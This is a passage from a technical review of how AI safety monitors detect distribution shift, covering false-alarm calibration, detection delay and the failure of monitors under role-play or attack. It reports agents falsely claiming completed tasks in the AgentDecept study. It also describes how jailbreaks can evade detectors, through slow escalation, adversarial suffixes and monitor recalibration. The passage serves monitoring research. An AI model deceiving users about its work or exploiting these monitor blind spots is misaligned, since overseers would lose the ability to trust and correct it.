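The table applies the formula to three lengths of text. The last column uses Lorden's bound to estimate the detection delay for a shift of half a standard deviation.

| Average run length | 500-token reply | 2,000-token conversation | 20,000-token session | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 5% | 18% | 86% | 74 tokens |
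| 200,000 tokens | 0.25% | 1% | 10% | 98 tokens |
| 2,000,000 tokens | 0.025% | 0.1% | 1% | 116 tokens |

In theory, making false alarms 200 times rarer adds only 42 tokens of delay. Correlated scores increase the added delay considerably. In the earlier example of a one-deviation shift where neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94, each token after the first added only about 0.015 nats of evidence. Going from a run length of 10,000 to 200,000 would then add about 200 tokens of delay, compared with 6 if the scores were independent.

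*An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) describes a stricter alternative to the average run length that limits the chance of a false alarm in any m consecutive observations. If engineers set m to the length of a long conversation, this roughly limits the share of harmless conversations flagged.

### When attacks are rare

Even if a detector flags only 1% of harmless conversations, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and the detector flags 80% of attacks. In 10,000 conversations, it will raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 true ones, or about 125 false alarms for each true one. If each review took five minutes, someone would spend more than ten hours on false alarms for every attack found.

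In general:

false alarms per true alarm = (1 − π)f / (πd)

Here π is the share of conversations that are attacks, f is the share of harmless conversations flagged, and d is the share of attacks flagged. With d at 80%, the ratio is:

| Attacks | 1% of harmless conversations flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 125 | 12 |

The detectors tested on jailbreaks would do much worse than this at their published settings. On one test set, SafeDream flagged 89% of attacks and 7.9% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, those rates would produce about 890 false alarms for every true one. This problem is easy to overlook in studies that use equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts.

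A shift detector could have a better ratio, because harmless role-play can also make a monitor unreliable and is far more common than attacks. But estimating the ratio would require knowing how often monitors become unreliable in ordinary use.

### Timing a hallucination detector

Itkin's study of hallucinations is the closest measured analogue to regime-shift detection, with labelled change points and a fixed average run length. It used 2,700 replies, averaging about 120 tokens each, from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked every hallucinated passage. At least one hallucination appeared in 943 replies. Each detector had to raise an alarm after the first hallucinated token, using the 33 measurements described earlier, none of which came from activations.

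Itkin compared several detectors at a run length of 100 tokens. In the learned CUSUM, a recurrent network read the tokens in order, kept a running summary of them, and estimated the log-odds that each one was hallucinated. CUSUM then added up the estimates.

| Detector | Average delay when caught | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
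| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, single-token threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| Theoretical minimum | 1.3 tokens | – |

The learned CUSUM was the fastest detector, but it missed about three-quarters of the hallucinations. All the detectors except the decision trees caught fewer than a third, although Itkin says this of every detector. Counting each missed hallucination as a delay until the end of the reply raised the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens, about half the length of a typical reply.

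Averaging delay only over the cases caught can be misleading, because a detector that catches a few obvious cases immediately will look faster than one that also catches the difficult cases a little later. One solution is to count late alarms as misses. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) takes this approach. For a given average run length, it looks for the rule most likely to raise an alarm within a fixed window after the change.

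Itkin counted a hallucination as missed if the detector raised an alarm before the hallucination began, so some of the misses were false alarms. This probably explains why the learned CUSUM caught more hallucinations with stricter thresholds, from 19% at a run length of 50 to 24% at 100 and 32% at 200. A higher threshold can't make a detector more sensitive, but it can prevent a false alarm before the hallucination starts.

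A run length of 100 is also far too short for practical use. If false alarms were spread evenly, about 70% of harmless 120-token replies would trigger one. Limiting this to 1% would require a run length of about 12,000 tokens. At that setting, Itkin's formula predicts a delay of 12 tokens, up from 5.9 at a run length of 100. Actual delays were about twice the predicted ones. The average hallucinated passage lasted 11 tokens, so many would end before the alarm.

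### A better score or more accumulation?

The learned CUSUM cut the linear classifier's delay by 19.3 tokens, and Itkin worked out where the improvement came from by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Delay before | Delay after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the linear score with decision trees | 30.8 | 17.9 | 12.9 |
| Add up the scores with CUSUM | 17.9 | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| Replace the trees with a recurrent network | 13.4 | 11.5 | 1.9 |

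Two-thirds of the improvement came from a better score for each token and less than a quarter from accumulation. The gain from the last step, a recurrent network, was small enough to be chance. When Itkin retrained the detectors with five random seeds, accumulation shortened the delay by an average of 3.4 ± 0.7 tokens and the recurrent network by 0.9 ± 1.6.

Accumulation probably helped so little because hallucinated passages are short and most of the evidence comes at the start. Itkin cites earlier work in which detection had an AUROC of about 0.8 on the first token of a hallucination but near 0.5 on later tokens, so a detector that misses the first token has little evidence left to accumulate.

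However, better scores were hard to find. Itkin generated five more answers to each prompt and measured how much they contradicted the original answer. This added an estimated 0.83 nats of evidence per token, but a detector trained with this information was no faster. Training the network to give less variable scores on accurate text didn't help either, because it also reduced the difference between the scores for accurate and hallucinated text.

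Itkin suggests that detectors need measurements whose average changes when a hallucination starts, and mentions probes on a model's internal state as one possibility. The study didn't test such probes, so its results show the downside of keeping false alarms rare but not how fast an activation detector could be.

### Warnings before a repetition loop

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to study repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches the length limit. Its evaluation method, PREWARN, sets each probe's threshold to flag a chosen share of healthy replies (those without a loop) in validation data, then measures how long before or after the start of the loop the first alarm comes.

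The researchers sampled ten replies to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 5 identified the loops and where they began, and people checked its labels in the test data. Loops occurred in 3% to 9% of the main test replies. The probes were linear and read one layer. The researchers trained them to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop.

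The table shows results at three settings. The percentages are the share of flagged loops in which the first alarm came before the loop began, and the token counts are the median position of that alarm.

| Model | AUROC | 1% of healthy replies flagged | 5% flagged | 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.999 | 43%, 38 tokens after | 66%, 172 before | 75%, 253 before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.999 | 18%, 250 after | 59%, 137 before | 72%, 368 before |
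| Mistral-7B | 0.992 | 8%, 300 after | 26%, 108 after | 38%, 57 after |

The probes have nearly the same AUROC, but the timing of their alarms is very different. At the 5% setting, the Apertus and Llama probes gave useful warning, while the Mistral probe usually raised its first alarm after the loop had started. Random alarms at the same setting would have come before the loop in 25%, 34% and 17% of the loops they flagged, so the Mistral probe did only a little better than chance by this measure.

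Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% delayed the median alarm by 210 tokens on Apertus, 387 on Llama and 192 on Mistral. For CUSUM with independent scores and a sudden shift of half a standard deviation, Lorden's bound implies that a fivefold reduction would add about 13 tokens of delay. The comparison is loose because these probes used a threshold on single tokens, but the longer delays make sense if the signal builds gradually, since it would then take longer to reach a higher threshold. On Apertus and Llama, the probes did flag more and more tokens as the loop approached.

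### Why AUROC missed the difference

De Negri and colleagues calculated AUROC from the highest token score in each reply, wherever it occurred. A rule that raised an alarm only at the last token of replies that hit the length limit had an AUROC of at least 0.999 on all three models, even though the alarm came too late to be a warning because the loop had already filled the rest of the reply.

In another test, they changed the token scores within each reply but kept the highest score the same, so the AUROC stayed the same. At the 1% setting, shuffling the scores made 95% to 96% of first alarms come before the loop. Keeping only the highest score and setting the others to the minimum lowered that share to between 1% and 2%. Neither version is a usable monitor, but together they show that AUROC puts almost no constraint on when the first alarm comes.

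The same problem has occurred in medicine. De Negri and colleagues cite a study of a widely used sepsis predictor that had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before doctors had begun to act on their suspicions, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

The timing also got worse on unfamiliar text. The researchers kept the 5% thresholds and tested the probes on programming and medical prompts held out of training. The Llama probe flagged only 0.3% of healthy replies, but its median alarm moved from 137 tokens before the loop to 83 tokens after it. The probe's scores seem to have shifted downward on these prompts. Judged by its false-alarm rate alone, the monitor would have appeared to improve.

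Two attempts to strengthen the signal had limited success. Training small adapters in the layers below the probe more than doubled the share of tokens the probe flagged just before a loop, but many of the new flags came more than a thousand tokens early. On Apertus, the share of loops with an early first alarm rose only from 66% to 70% when the probes with and without adapters read the same layer. Requiring 16 or 64 consecutive high scores didn't bring the first alarm forward either, even though the researchers lowered the threshold in each case to use the full false-alarm budget.

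De Negri and colleagues report that an earlier CUSUM detector, which added up scores from the last-layer activations of reasoning models, flagged 64% to 76% of loops before they began. Its false-positive rate was 24% to 34%, so the results don't show whether CUSUM would work at a 1% rate.

Repetition is an unusual failure in that, on Apertus and Llama, most loops start after a healthy reply would have ended, so a probe can do well partly by tracking length. The start of a loop is also defined strictly, as the first token of the first cycle, before any text has repeated. Some of the "late" alarms may therefore have come before a reader would have noticed the loop.

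### Ranking well and catching nothing

Gao's audit of alarm policies shows that calibration can fail even without a timing problem. In AgentDojo, which hides instructions in a tool's output, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts but caught none of the 38 unsafe tasks at the 5% setting.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every harmful case at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 92% score lower than every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless cases misses every harmful case. The few high-scoring harmless cases have little effect on AUROC, but they determine how high the threshold must be.

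Gao's monitor also raised no false alarms on the 75 test tasks that contained a safe attempt, so its threshold was stricter than necessary for these tasks. The two main monitors' thresholds were too loose at the 10% setting, and they raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of the same tasks.

Chance is unlikely to explain this second result. Gao set the thresholds on 100 tasks, with a procedure that should keep the true false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. The better of the two monitors then produced 14 false alarms in 75 test tasks. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, the chance of at least that many would have been about 0.2%. The test tasks must have differed from the calibration tasks in some way that affected the scores.

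False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of task, so people who use a monitor for that kind of work may see far more of them than its overall rate suggests. At the 5% setting, a comparison monitor that read text instead of activations flagged 2.7% of tasks overall, but 14% of those set in the messaging app Slack.

### How many harmless cases does calibration need?

Gao's minimum of 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% threshold at 95% confidence comes from a general formula:

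m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

If we accept a 5% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds our chosen limit, we need 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Each case must be a separate conversation or task. Thousands of tokens from a few conversations don't count as thousands of cases, because tokens in the same conversation are related.

These minimums are enough to certify a threshold, but not to ensure that it's useful. With only 59 harmless cases, the threshold has to be their highest score. With 372 requests in another test, Gao could use the 12th-highest score and still certify a false-alarm rate below 5%, which let the monitor catch more cases. The monitor, which predicted whether a model would refuse a request, caught 72% of refusals at the 5% setting and had an AUROC of 0.93.

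In a fourth setting, agents carried out tasks in a web browser. There were only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few to set a threshold even for a 10% false-alarm rate. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.87. Reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would have been technically accurate but misleading, because the procedure raised no alarms on harmful cases either.

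If attacks make up one conversation in 10,000, a detector that raises no more than one false alarm per true one could flag at most 0.008% of harmless conversations. The formula then requires about 37,000 harmless conversations for calibration. A company with many users could easily collect that many conversations, but about four of them would be attacks. If nobody removed those, one high-scoring attack could set the threshold so high that the detector would miss similar attacks in future.

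The share of cases missed also depends on how many attempts count as one case. When Gao recalibrated the AgentDojo monitors for one attempt per task instead of ten, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts. A harmless task is more likely to produce a high score over more attempts, so the threshold has to be higher.

Training a monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates might help. On the refusal task, Gao trained a monitor with an objective that rewarded good ranking only where the false-alarm rate was below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting the monitor caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at the 5% setting did much worse, catching 57% of refusals instead of 72%. Gao ran these experiments after seeing the test results, so they are exploratory.

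### Deceptive agents

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents honestly report their work under pressure. The agents did everyday tasks in simulated apps while facing pressures such as usage limits, corrupted files and orders from a supposed authority. In one task, an agent used up its query quota before deleting any emails, then told the user it had deleted all of them.

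A judge model labelled three kinds of deception: false claims, concealment and evasive wording. The researchers trained a probe for each and tested them on transcripts from Gemini models. The AUROC was 0.979 for the false-claims probe and 0.943 for a combination of all three.

The table shows the share of deceptive tasks that the probes caught. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds to flag a given share of neutral turns, but they counted a task as caught if the probe flagged any of its turns. The tasks averaged 16 turns, so the last column estimates how many harmless 16-turn tasks would have at least one false alarm if the turns were independent.

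| Neutral turns flagged | False-claims probe | All three probes | Estimated harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 18% | 15% |
| 2% | 57% | 36% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 74% | 56% |

At the 1% setting, the probes may have been barely better than random alarms, which would also flag about 15% of 16-turn tasks. At 5%, the false-claims probe caught all 37 deceptive tasks, but it might have flagged more than half of the honest ones. This estimate is rough because false alarms may cluster in a few tasks and the Gemini transcripts may have been shorter than average. Measuring the false-alarm rate per task would have settled the question.

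The false-claims probe caught 7 tasks with the false-alarm rate set at 1% and 37 with it set at 5%. Most of the deceptive tasks must therefore have peaked just below the highest-scoring neutral turns. A small shift in scores, up or down, would greatly change how many tasks a fixed threshold caught.

The activations also came from a different model than the agents that did the deceiving. Zhang and colleagues replayed the agents' transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and probed how it represented their text at layer 27. This could be a practical way to monitor a model whose activations are unavailable, but it provides little evidence about whether deception changes the deceiving model's internal state.

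### What carries over to jailbreaks?

The problems with false alarms carry over most directly to detectors for other failures, because they depend on harmless text and not on the failure being detected. A jailbreak detector faces the same compounding of false alarms over tokens and turns, shortage of independent calibration cases, and differences between kinds of text.

The delays carry over less well to jailbreaks. A jailbreak can affect an entire reply or the rest of a conversation, which gives CUSUM much longer to accumulate evidence than an 11-token hallucination does. CUSUM helped considerably with adversarial suffixes. But a jailbreak, unlike a hallucination or a loop, can involve an attacker who is trying to avoid detection. An attacker who escalates slowly can produce the kind of gradual signal that a strict threshold detects late or misses.

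A delay becomes a miss when the conversation ends before the alarm. If a detector scores a five-turn conversation once per turn and is allowed to flag 1% of harmless conversations, it must average about 500 turns between false alarms. That requires about 6.2 nats of evidence before an alarm. By Lorden's formula, the detector would need a shift of about 2.5 standard deviations to raise the alarm within two turns of the change. This is nearly as large as the gap between harmless and harmful messages in the example used to introduce regime shifts.

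Scoring every token reduces the shift required. For the same 1% limit in a 2,000-token conversation, the detector needs 12.2 nats of evidence. If a jailbreak affected a single 500-token reply and the scores were independent, a lasting shift of about 0.2 standard deviations would supply that much before the reply ended. If neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94, a sudden shift of one standard deviation would supply about 4.3 nats at its first token and 7.7 over the rest of the reply, for a total just short of 12.2. A shift too gradual to produce that initial jump would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations.

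## Does an alarm mean that the safety monitors have become unreliable?

Even a timely shift alarm shows only that the activations have changed. Whether the safety monitor has become unreliable depends on how its scores relate to the correct label for each conversation. A deployed system rarely has these labels because someone would have to read the conversations and assign them. Without labels, or a strong assumption about what kind of change has happened, no statistic computed from activations can determine whether the monitor is still reliable. Several methods partly solve this problem with a supply of labels, but they measure a monitor's performance over many conversations and would be slow to detect a failure within one.

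### Shift, harm and monitor failure

A shift is a change in the distribution of the activations. Harm lies in what the user asks for or what the model writes. A monitor fails when its error rate rises above the level expected from its calibration. Any of these can happen without the others. A user who bluntly asks for malware may cause harm without a shift or a monitor failure, because engineers usually calibrate monitors on blunt requests. A harmless role-play can shift the activations and make a lie detector unreliable.

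Researchers who study image classifiers have also encountered confusion between unusual inputs and errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) separates inputs that differ from a classifier's training data from inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The two groups overlap only partly, and even the training data usually contains some images that the classifier misjudges. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found that ranking detectors by how well they spot unusual inputs doesn't identify the best ones for spotting errors. A shift detector that is good at detecting jailbreaks or new topics could therefore be a poor guide to a monitor's mistakes.

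The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Monitor reliable | Monitor unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **No shift** | An ordinary chat like those used in calibration | A familiar kind of chat that the monitor has always misjudged |
| **Shift** | A conversation with new vocabulary that the probe still reads correctly | The chakras role-play, in which Gemma's truth direction reversed |

Some evidence suggests that a probe can keep working after a shift. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests a frozen probe for binding errors, in which a model attaches a fact in its prompt to the wrong thing. After a change to the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of interfering material, the probe still predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested, with an average advantage of 0.10. When two of these changes were combined, it kept the advantage on five of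 the six. However, a probe can remain better than an alternative and still lose its calibration, so that its threshold becomes wrong.

### Alarms on the wrong classifier

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a shift detector on the scores of four classifiers that read text. The detector computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the latest 100 or 200 scores and a set of reference scores. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 87% of 800 runs, the detector raised its alarm after the change and raised none on a matched stream without a change. When it used the latest 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 40 prompts after the change.

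These are good results for detecting a shift, but they show little about monitor failure. The old prompts were harmless and the new ones were mostly harmful, so scores would have risen suddenly even if the classifier was working perfectly.

An alarm can have little to do with harm, as an accident in the experiment shows. In one condition, Leong hid harmful passages in long harmless documents, but the software passed only the first 1,000 characters of each document to the classifiers, which cut the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 documents. The detector still raised an alarm after an average of 25 to 47 documents, depending on the classifier, apparently in response to the harmless text around the missing passages.

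In another test, Leong used 22 harmful prompts with optimised suffixes that had fooled one of the classifiers, DeBERTa, into scoring them as safe. On DeBERTa's scores, the detector missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because the scores resembled those of safe prompts. Another classifier, Llama Guard, correctly gave the same prompts higher scores, with the average rising from 0.05 to 0.78, and the detector raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. The alarm was more common on the classifier that was working. The exact rates mean little, because all the runs reused the same 22 prompts and four of these lost their suffixes when the software shortened them. But the pattern makes sense, since a successful attack makes harmful prompts look normal to the classifier.

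Reading the classifiers' internal representations instead of their scores removes this blind spot but makes the detector less selective. Leong's second detector compared these representations and caught all 120 test shifts in the first full window. It responded equally fast to every kind of shift and on every classifier, so the timing of its alarm did not indicate how much a shift mattered.

Ordinary variety in harmless prompts also causes alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and multi-turn chats, the score detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Before the test, Leong had removed the 62% of creative prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe. If those prompts were harmless, DeBERTa was unreliable on creative writing,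 and an alarm when a stream turned to fiction would have been justified.

### Two worlds with the same activations

A small example shows why more data or a better statistic can't close this gap. Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 conversations and flags 100 of them. The two worlds below have identical activations, token by token, and each has 100 harmful conversations. They differ only in which conversations are harmful.

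| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations among the 100 flagged | 90 | 10 |
| Harmful conversations among the 900 not flagged | 10 | 90 |
| Share of harmful conversations caught | 90% | 10% |
| Share of harmless conversations flagged | 1.1% | 10% |

Any shift detector computes its statistic from the activations, which are identical in both worlds, so the statistic is the same at every token. The detector therefore raises an alarm in both worlds or in neither, and its result will be misleading in one of them. Running it for longer would only produce more identical data.

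Identical activations can have different labels because some labels depend on facts outside the text. A model given the same text computes the same activations, so if an agent reports that last night's backup finished, and nothing in its context shows whether it did, the activations are the same whether the report is true or false. Other labels, such as whether a reply contains working instructions for an attack, depend only on the text. For these, engineers don't know which rule holds for a new kind of text, because many different rules fit the labels in their calibration set.

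*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) states the general result. Let x be an input, here the activations, and y its true label. Even someone who knew the complete distribution of x and y before the shift, and the complete distribution of x after it, could work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if those facts, together with assumptions about the shift, determined one possible value for

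p_after(y | x)

A monitor's accuracy after a shift depends on the probability of each label given the input after the shift. Without new labels, therefore, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method that assumes labels still relate to activations as they did before will work after a change of vocabulary but fail if that relationship reverses, as it did in Gemma.

### Reweighting for harmless shifts

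WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues that adapted to a younger group of hospital patients, makes that assumption and then tests it. It runs two betting tests side by side. One reads only the inputs and looks for a change in what kind of case is arriving. The other reads the model's errors, such as the difference between a predicted and an actual value, and ranks each new error among reference errors. When the input test detects a change, WATCH starts giving each reference case a weight:

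w(x) = (frequency of cases like x now) / (frequency of cases like x in the reference data)

Suppose the reference data has 98 ordinary chats, on which a monitor's errors were all below 0.3, and two role-plays with errors of 0.6 and 0.7. A new role-play has an error of 0.5. Three of the 101 errors, counting the new one, are at least that large. That is about 3%, and a run of such results would soon look like a failure. If role-plays now make up half of all conversations, reweighting the data to match gives each role-play a weight of 25 and each ordinary chat a weight of about 0.51. The three large errors then have 75 of the total weight of 125, or 60%, so an error of 0.5 is not unusual for a role-play. This conclusion rests on only two reference cases, a weakness of any reweighting towards a rare kind of text.

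Running the two tests together gives a diagnosis:

| Input test | Error test after reweighting | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | A mild change that the reweighting has handled |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs too different from the reference data for reweighting |
| Quiet | Alarm | The relation between inputs and correct answers has changed |

In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 cases in a way that didn't make the predictions less reliable. An ordinary betting test raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH didn't. On images, WATCH raised an alarm when the corruption was severe, but not when it was mild or moderate. When the relation between inputs and answers changed, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect the change on three datasets, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. An earlier method that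 tracked the error rate directly took 537 to 803. WATCH's advantage was much smaller when both methods instead controlled the average number of cases before a false alarm, and on one dataset it disappeared.

WATCH would be harder to use on activations. It estimates the weights by training a classifier to distinguish new cases from reference cases, which is too easy to do in thousands of dimensions. Leong tried a similar kind of reweighting on the internal representations of the four safety classifiers. On three of them, the new and old cases were perfectly separable, so every reference case got the same minimum weight, and the method stopped adapting even though it still appeared to work. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions fixed this for the two largest classifiers on one type of shift. For Llama Guard, the share of prediction sets (the sets of labels the method outputs as plausible)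 that contained the true label rose from 56% to 89%. The problem returned at 128 dimensions.

One of the small classifiers had the problem even without a shift. Leong split the harmless reference prompts at random into "old" and "new" groups. The classifier learned to tell the groups apart with 94% accuracy on its training examples but did little better than chance on other examples.

The theory behind WATCH also requires "bag sufficiency", a condition added in a corrected version of the paper. It means that a new observation may depend on which observations came before but not on their order. The correction doesn't affect the paper's experiments, where the cases were independent within each period. Conversations break the condition because order matters within them. One refusal placed after 32 harmful examples changed Llama's behaviour far more than the same refusal placed before them. The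 guarantee might still hold for a stream of separate conversations, with one score for each.

The diagnosis could also be misleading. A role-play that reverses a probe's direction probably also moves the activations a long way, so both tests would raise an alarm. WATCH would correctly report a problem but attribute it to unfamiliar inputs. An engineer might then collect more role-plays and recalibrate, which doesn't help when the direction has reversed.

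The largest obstacle is that the error test needs the true answer for every case, which the operator of a chatbot rarely has.

### Testing calibration against outcomes

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which also needs outcomes but doesn't need a reference set or an estimate of how the inputs have changed. It computes where each outcome falls within the model's forecast. If a model forecasts a temperature of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and the actual temperature is 22, the outcome is at the 84th percentile. A perfectly calibrated model's outcomes are spread evenly over the percentiles, but PITMonitor only requires that their distribution stay the same over time.

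Each percentile is ranked among the earlier ones, and a gambler bets on the rank using a histogram of past ranks. The total evidence is:

M_t = e_t (M_{t−1} + 1/(t(t + 1)))

Here e_t is the payoff of the latest bet for each unit staked, and M_0 is zero. The fraction 1/(t(t + 1)) is the starting wealth of a new gambler who joins at observation t, and these amounts add up to 1 over an unlimited stream. If nothing has changed, M_t therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and raising a false alarm, as long as the percentiles are independent and follow one distribution. But a gambler who joins at observation 1,000 starts with about a millionth of a unit and has to multiply it by about 20 million to raise an alarm alone.

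Farran tested PITMonitor on a simulated prediction task, with 10,000 streams for each of three kinds of change. Each stream had 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the others.

| Type of change | Average delay, PITMonitor | Average delay, ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 observations | 27 observations |
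| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 observations | 27 observations |
| Local at first, then spreading | 1,919 observations | 115 observations |

ADWIN was faster every time and raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. PITMonitor's advantage over ADWIN is a guarantee that holds however long it runs. The local change is probably the most relevant of the three to a safety monitor, because a role-play may corrupt a probe's readings on only one topic. PITMonitor took 25 times as long to detect the local change as the sudden global change.

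An alarm may mean that calibration has improved rather than worsened, because the method detects changes in either direction. Farran suggests inspecting the histogram afterwards to see which happened. The method can also miss a brief change, because it ranks new observations among all the earlier ones. It tests only for change, so it would never flag a monitor that had been unreliable from the first day.

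### A few true labels and many predicted ones

Labelling every conversation is too expensive for most operators, but another language model can label many of them cheaply. Its labels will contain errors. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of true labels to measure and remove the bias these errors cause. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

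error rate = P_unlabelled + (T_labelled − P_labelled)

P_unlabelled is the monitor's error rate on cases without a true label, calculated from the predicted labels. T_labelled and P_labelled are its error rates on cases with both labels, calculated from the true and predicted labels respectively. Suppose the predicted labels give an error rate of 4% on 1,500 conversations. On another 100, people find that the monitor was wrong on 8%, while the predicted labels give 3%. The corrected estimate is 4% + (8% − 3%) = 9%.

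The method raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds however bad the labelling model is, though a bad one delays detection. An alarm based on errors is much better than one that responds to any change, because a harmless change of topic doesn't count as an error.

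In the main language-model test, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions. Each time step supplied one true label and 15 predicted ones. From step 200, they added questions that the model couldn't answer. The average error rate passed the allowed level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when the method used only the true labels. With the best labelling model, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at step 450 on average. That was still about 170 steps late, even though the researchers had allowed a generous 25% chance of a false alarm. In an image test, a method that used no true labels never detected the problem.

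Some of this delay comes from averaging over the whole history. Suppose a monitor has an error rate of 2% for 1,000 steps, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and the error rate then jumps to 50%. Even if every label were correct and there were no random variation, the average would take another 117 steps to pass 7%.

The guarantee also requires the cases with true labels to be a random sample of all cases. In practice, people mostly review conversations that a monitor has flagged, where they can find false alarms but not misses. An operator would also have to label some unflagged conversations at random, but few of them would be attacks. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 500 has only a 5% chance of containing one. The method is therefore better suited to detecting a rise in false alarms than a rise in misses, unless the operator deliberately adds attacks to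 the stream.

WATCH, PITMonitor and prediction-powered monitoring all need dozens or hundreds of labelled cases after a change before they can detect it. That is reasonable for an operator who wants to know whether a monitor has deteriorated over a month of traffic, but a ten-turn role-play will end before any of these methods has enough cases.

### When the monitored system produces its own scores

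An operator with too few labels might instead monitor a system's own errors or scores while the system keeps adapting to new data. Han, Li and colleagues tested this in *The Premise Is the Problem* (October 2026), a study of time-series forecasting. A small adapter corrected a frozen model's forecasts as new data arrived, and a betting test monitored the adapter's errors for signs of trouble.

The forecasts covered 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values. This overlap alone invalidated the test. In simulated data where nothing changed, and with the adapter's learning switched off, the test should have raised a false alarm in at most about 3 of 60 runs. It raised one in 2 or 3 runs when every forecast had fresh targets, and in 58 or 59 when the targets overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the false-alarm guarantee in this simple case.

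On five streams of real data, including weather and electricity use, the frozen models' errors triggered the test in all 45 runs, even without an adapter. The errors were already dependent, and adaptation could make the dependence worse.

Adaptation also hid real changes. After a large and lasting change in the data, the adapter compensated within 96 steps, and a detector monitoring the adapter's errors raised no alarm in any of 45 runs. A detector monitoring the frozen model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of the 45, and in none of the matched runs without a change. The lack of alarms from the first detector was partly justified, because the adapter made smaller errors than the frozen model after a change on four of the five streams. On the weather stream, the adapter's errors were between 2 and 323 times as large as the frozen model's.

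Both problems have close parallels in activation monitoring, although Han and colleagues didn't test language models. A probe score averaged over the last ten tokens shares nine of them with the previous score, and a model's activations depend on text it has just written. Regularly recalibrating a safety monitor on its own recent scores could hide a long attack, just as the adapter hid changes. Running an unmodified copy beside the updated monitor would preserve evidence of the attack, and would take little extra compute if the monitor is a linear probe.

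### Questions with known answers

Software can test a truth probe within a single conversation without anyone having to label the conversation. At any point, it can copy the conversation, add a question whose answer is already known, and record the activations for a true answer and a false one. It then deletes the copy, and the user sees nothing. If the probe starts to score the false answers higher, it has failed in that context. Lampinen and colleagues used this procedure for research, but an operator could run it during deployment.

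The choice of questions is critical, because a standard set of science questions would have missed the topic-specific reversals in Gemma. Adding a few relevant questions to a general set isn't enough if they are all scored together. Suppose a working probe gets each question right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and the test has 18 general questions and two about the topic. A probe that has reversed on the topic gets both of those wrong, but a working probe also makes at least two errors about 26% of the time, so the total score is weak evidence of a reversal. Three questions about the topic, scored separately, would be much more informative, because a working probe would get all three wrong only once in 8,000 attempts.

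However, a live system would have to write and check the relevant questions automatically, using a model that hadn't taken part in the conversation and so hadn't taken on the same role. Lampinen and colleagues checked theirs by hand to make sure the answers were unambiguous. Some topics also lack agreed answers. The researchers included the chakras conversation partly because false claims about chakras are easier to identify than false claims about a model's consciousness. Reading a different layer probably won't avoid the need for such questions, since the reversals appeared about a third of the way through the model and persisted in the later layers.

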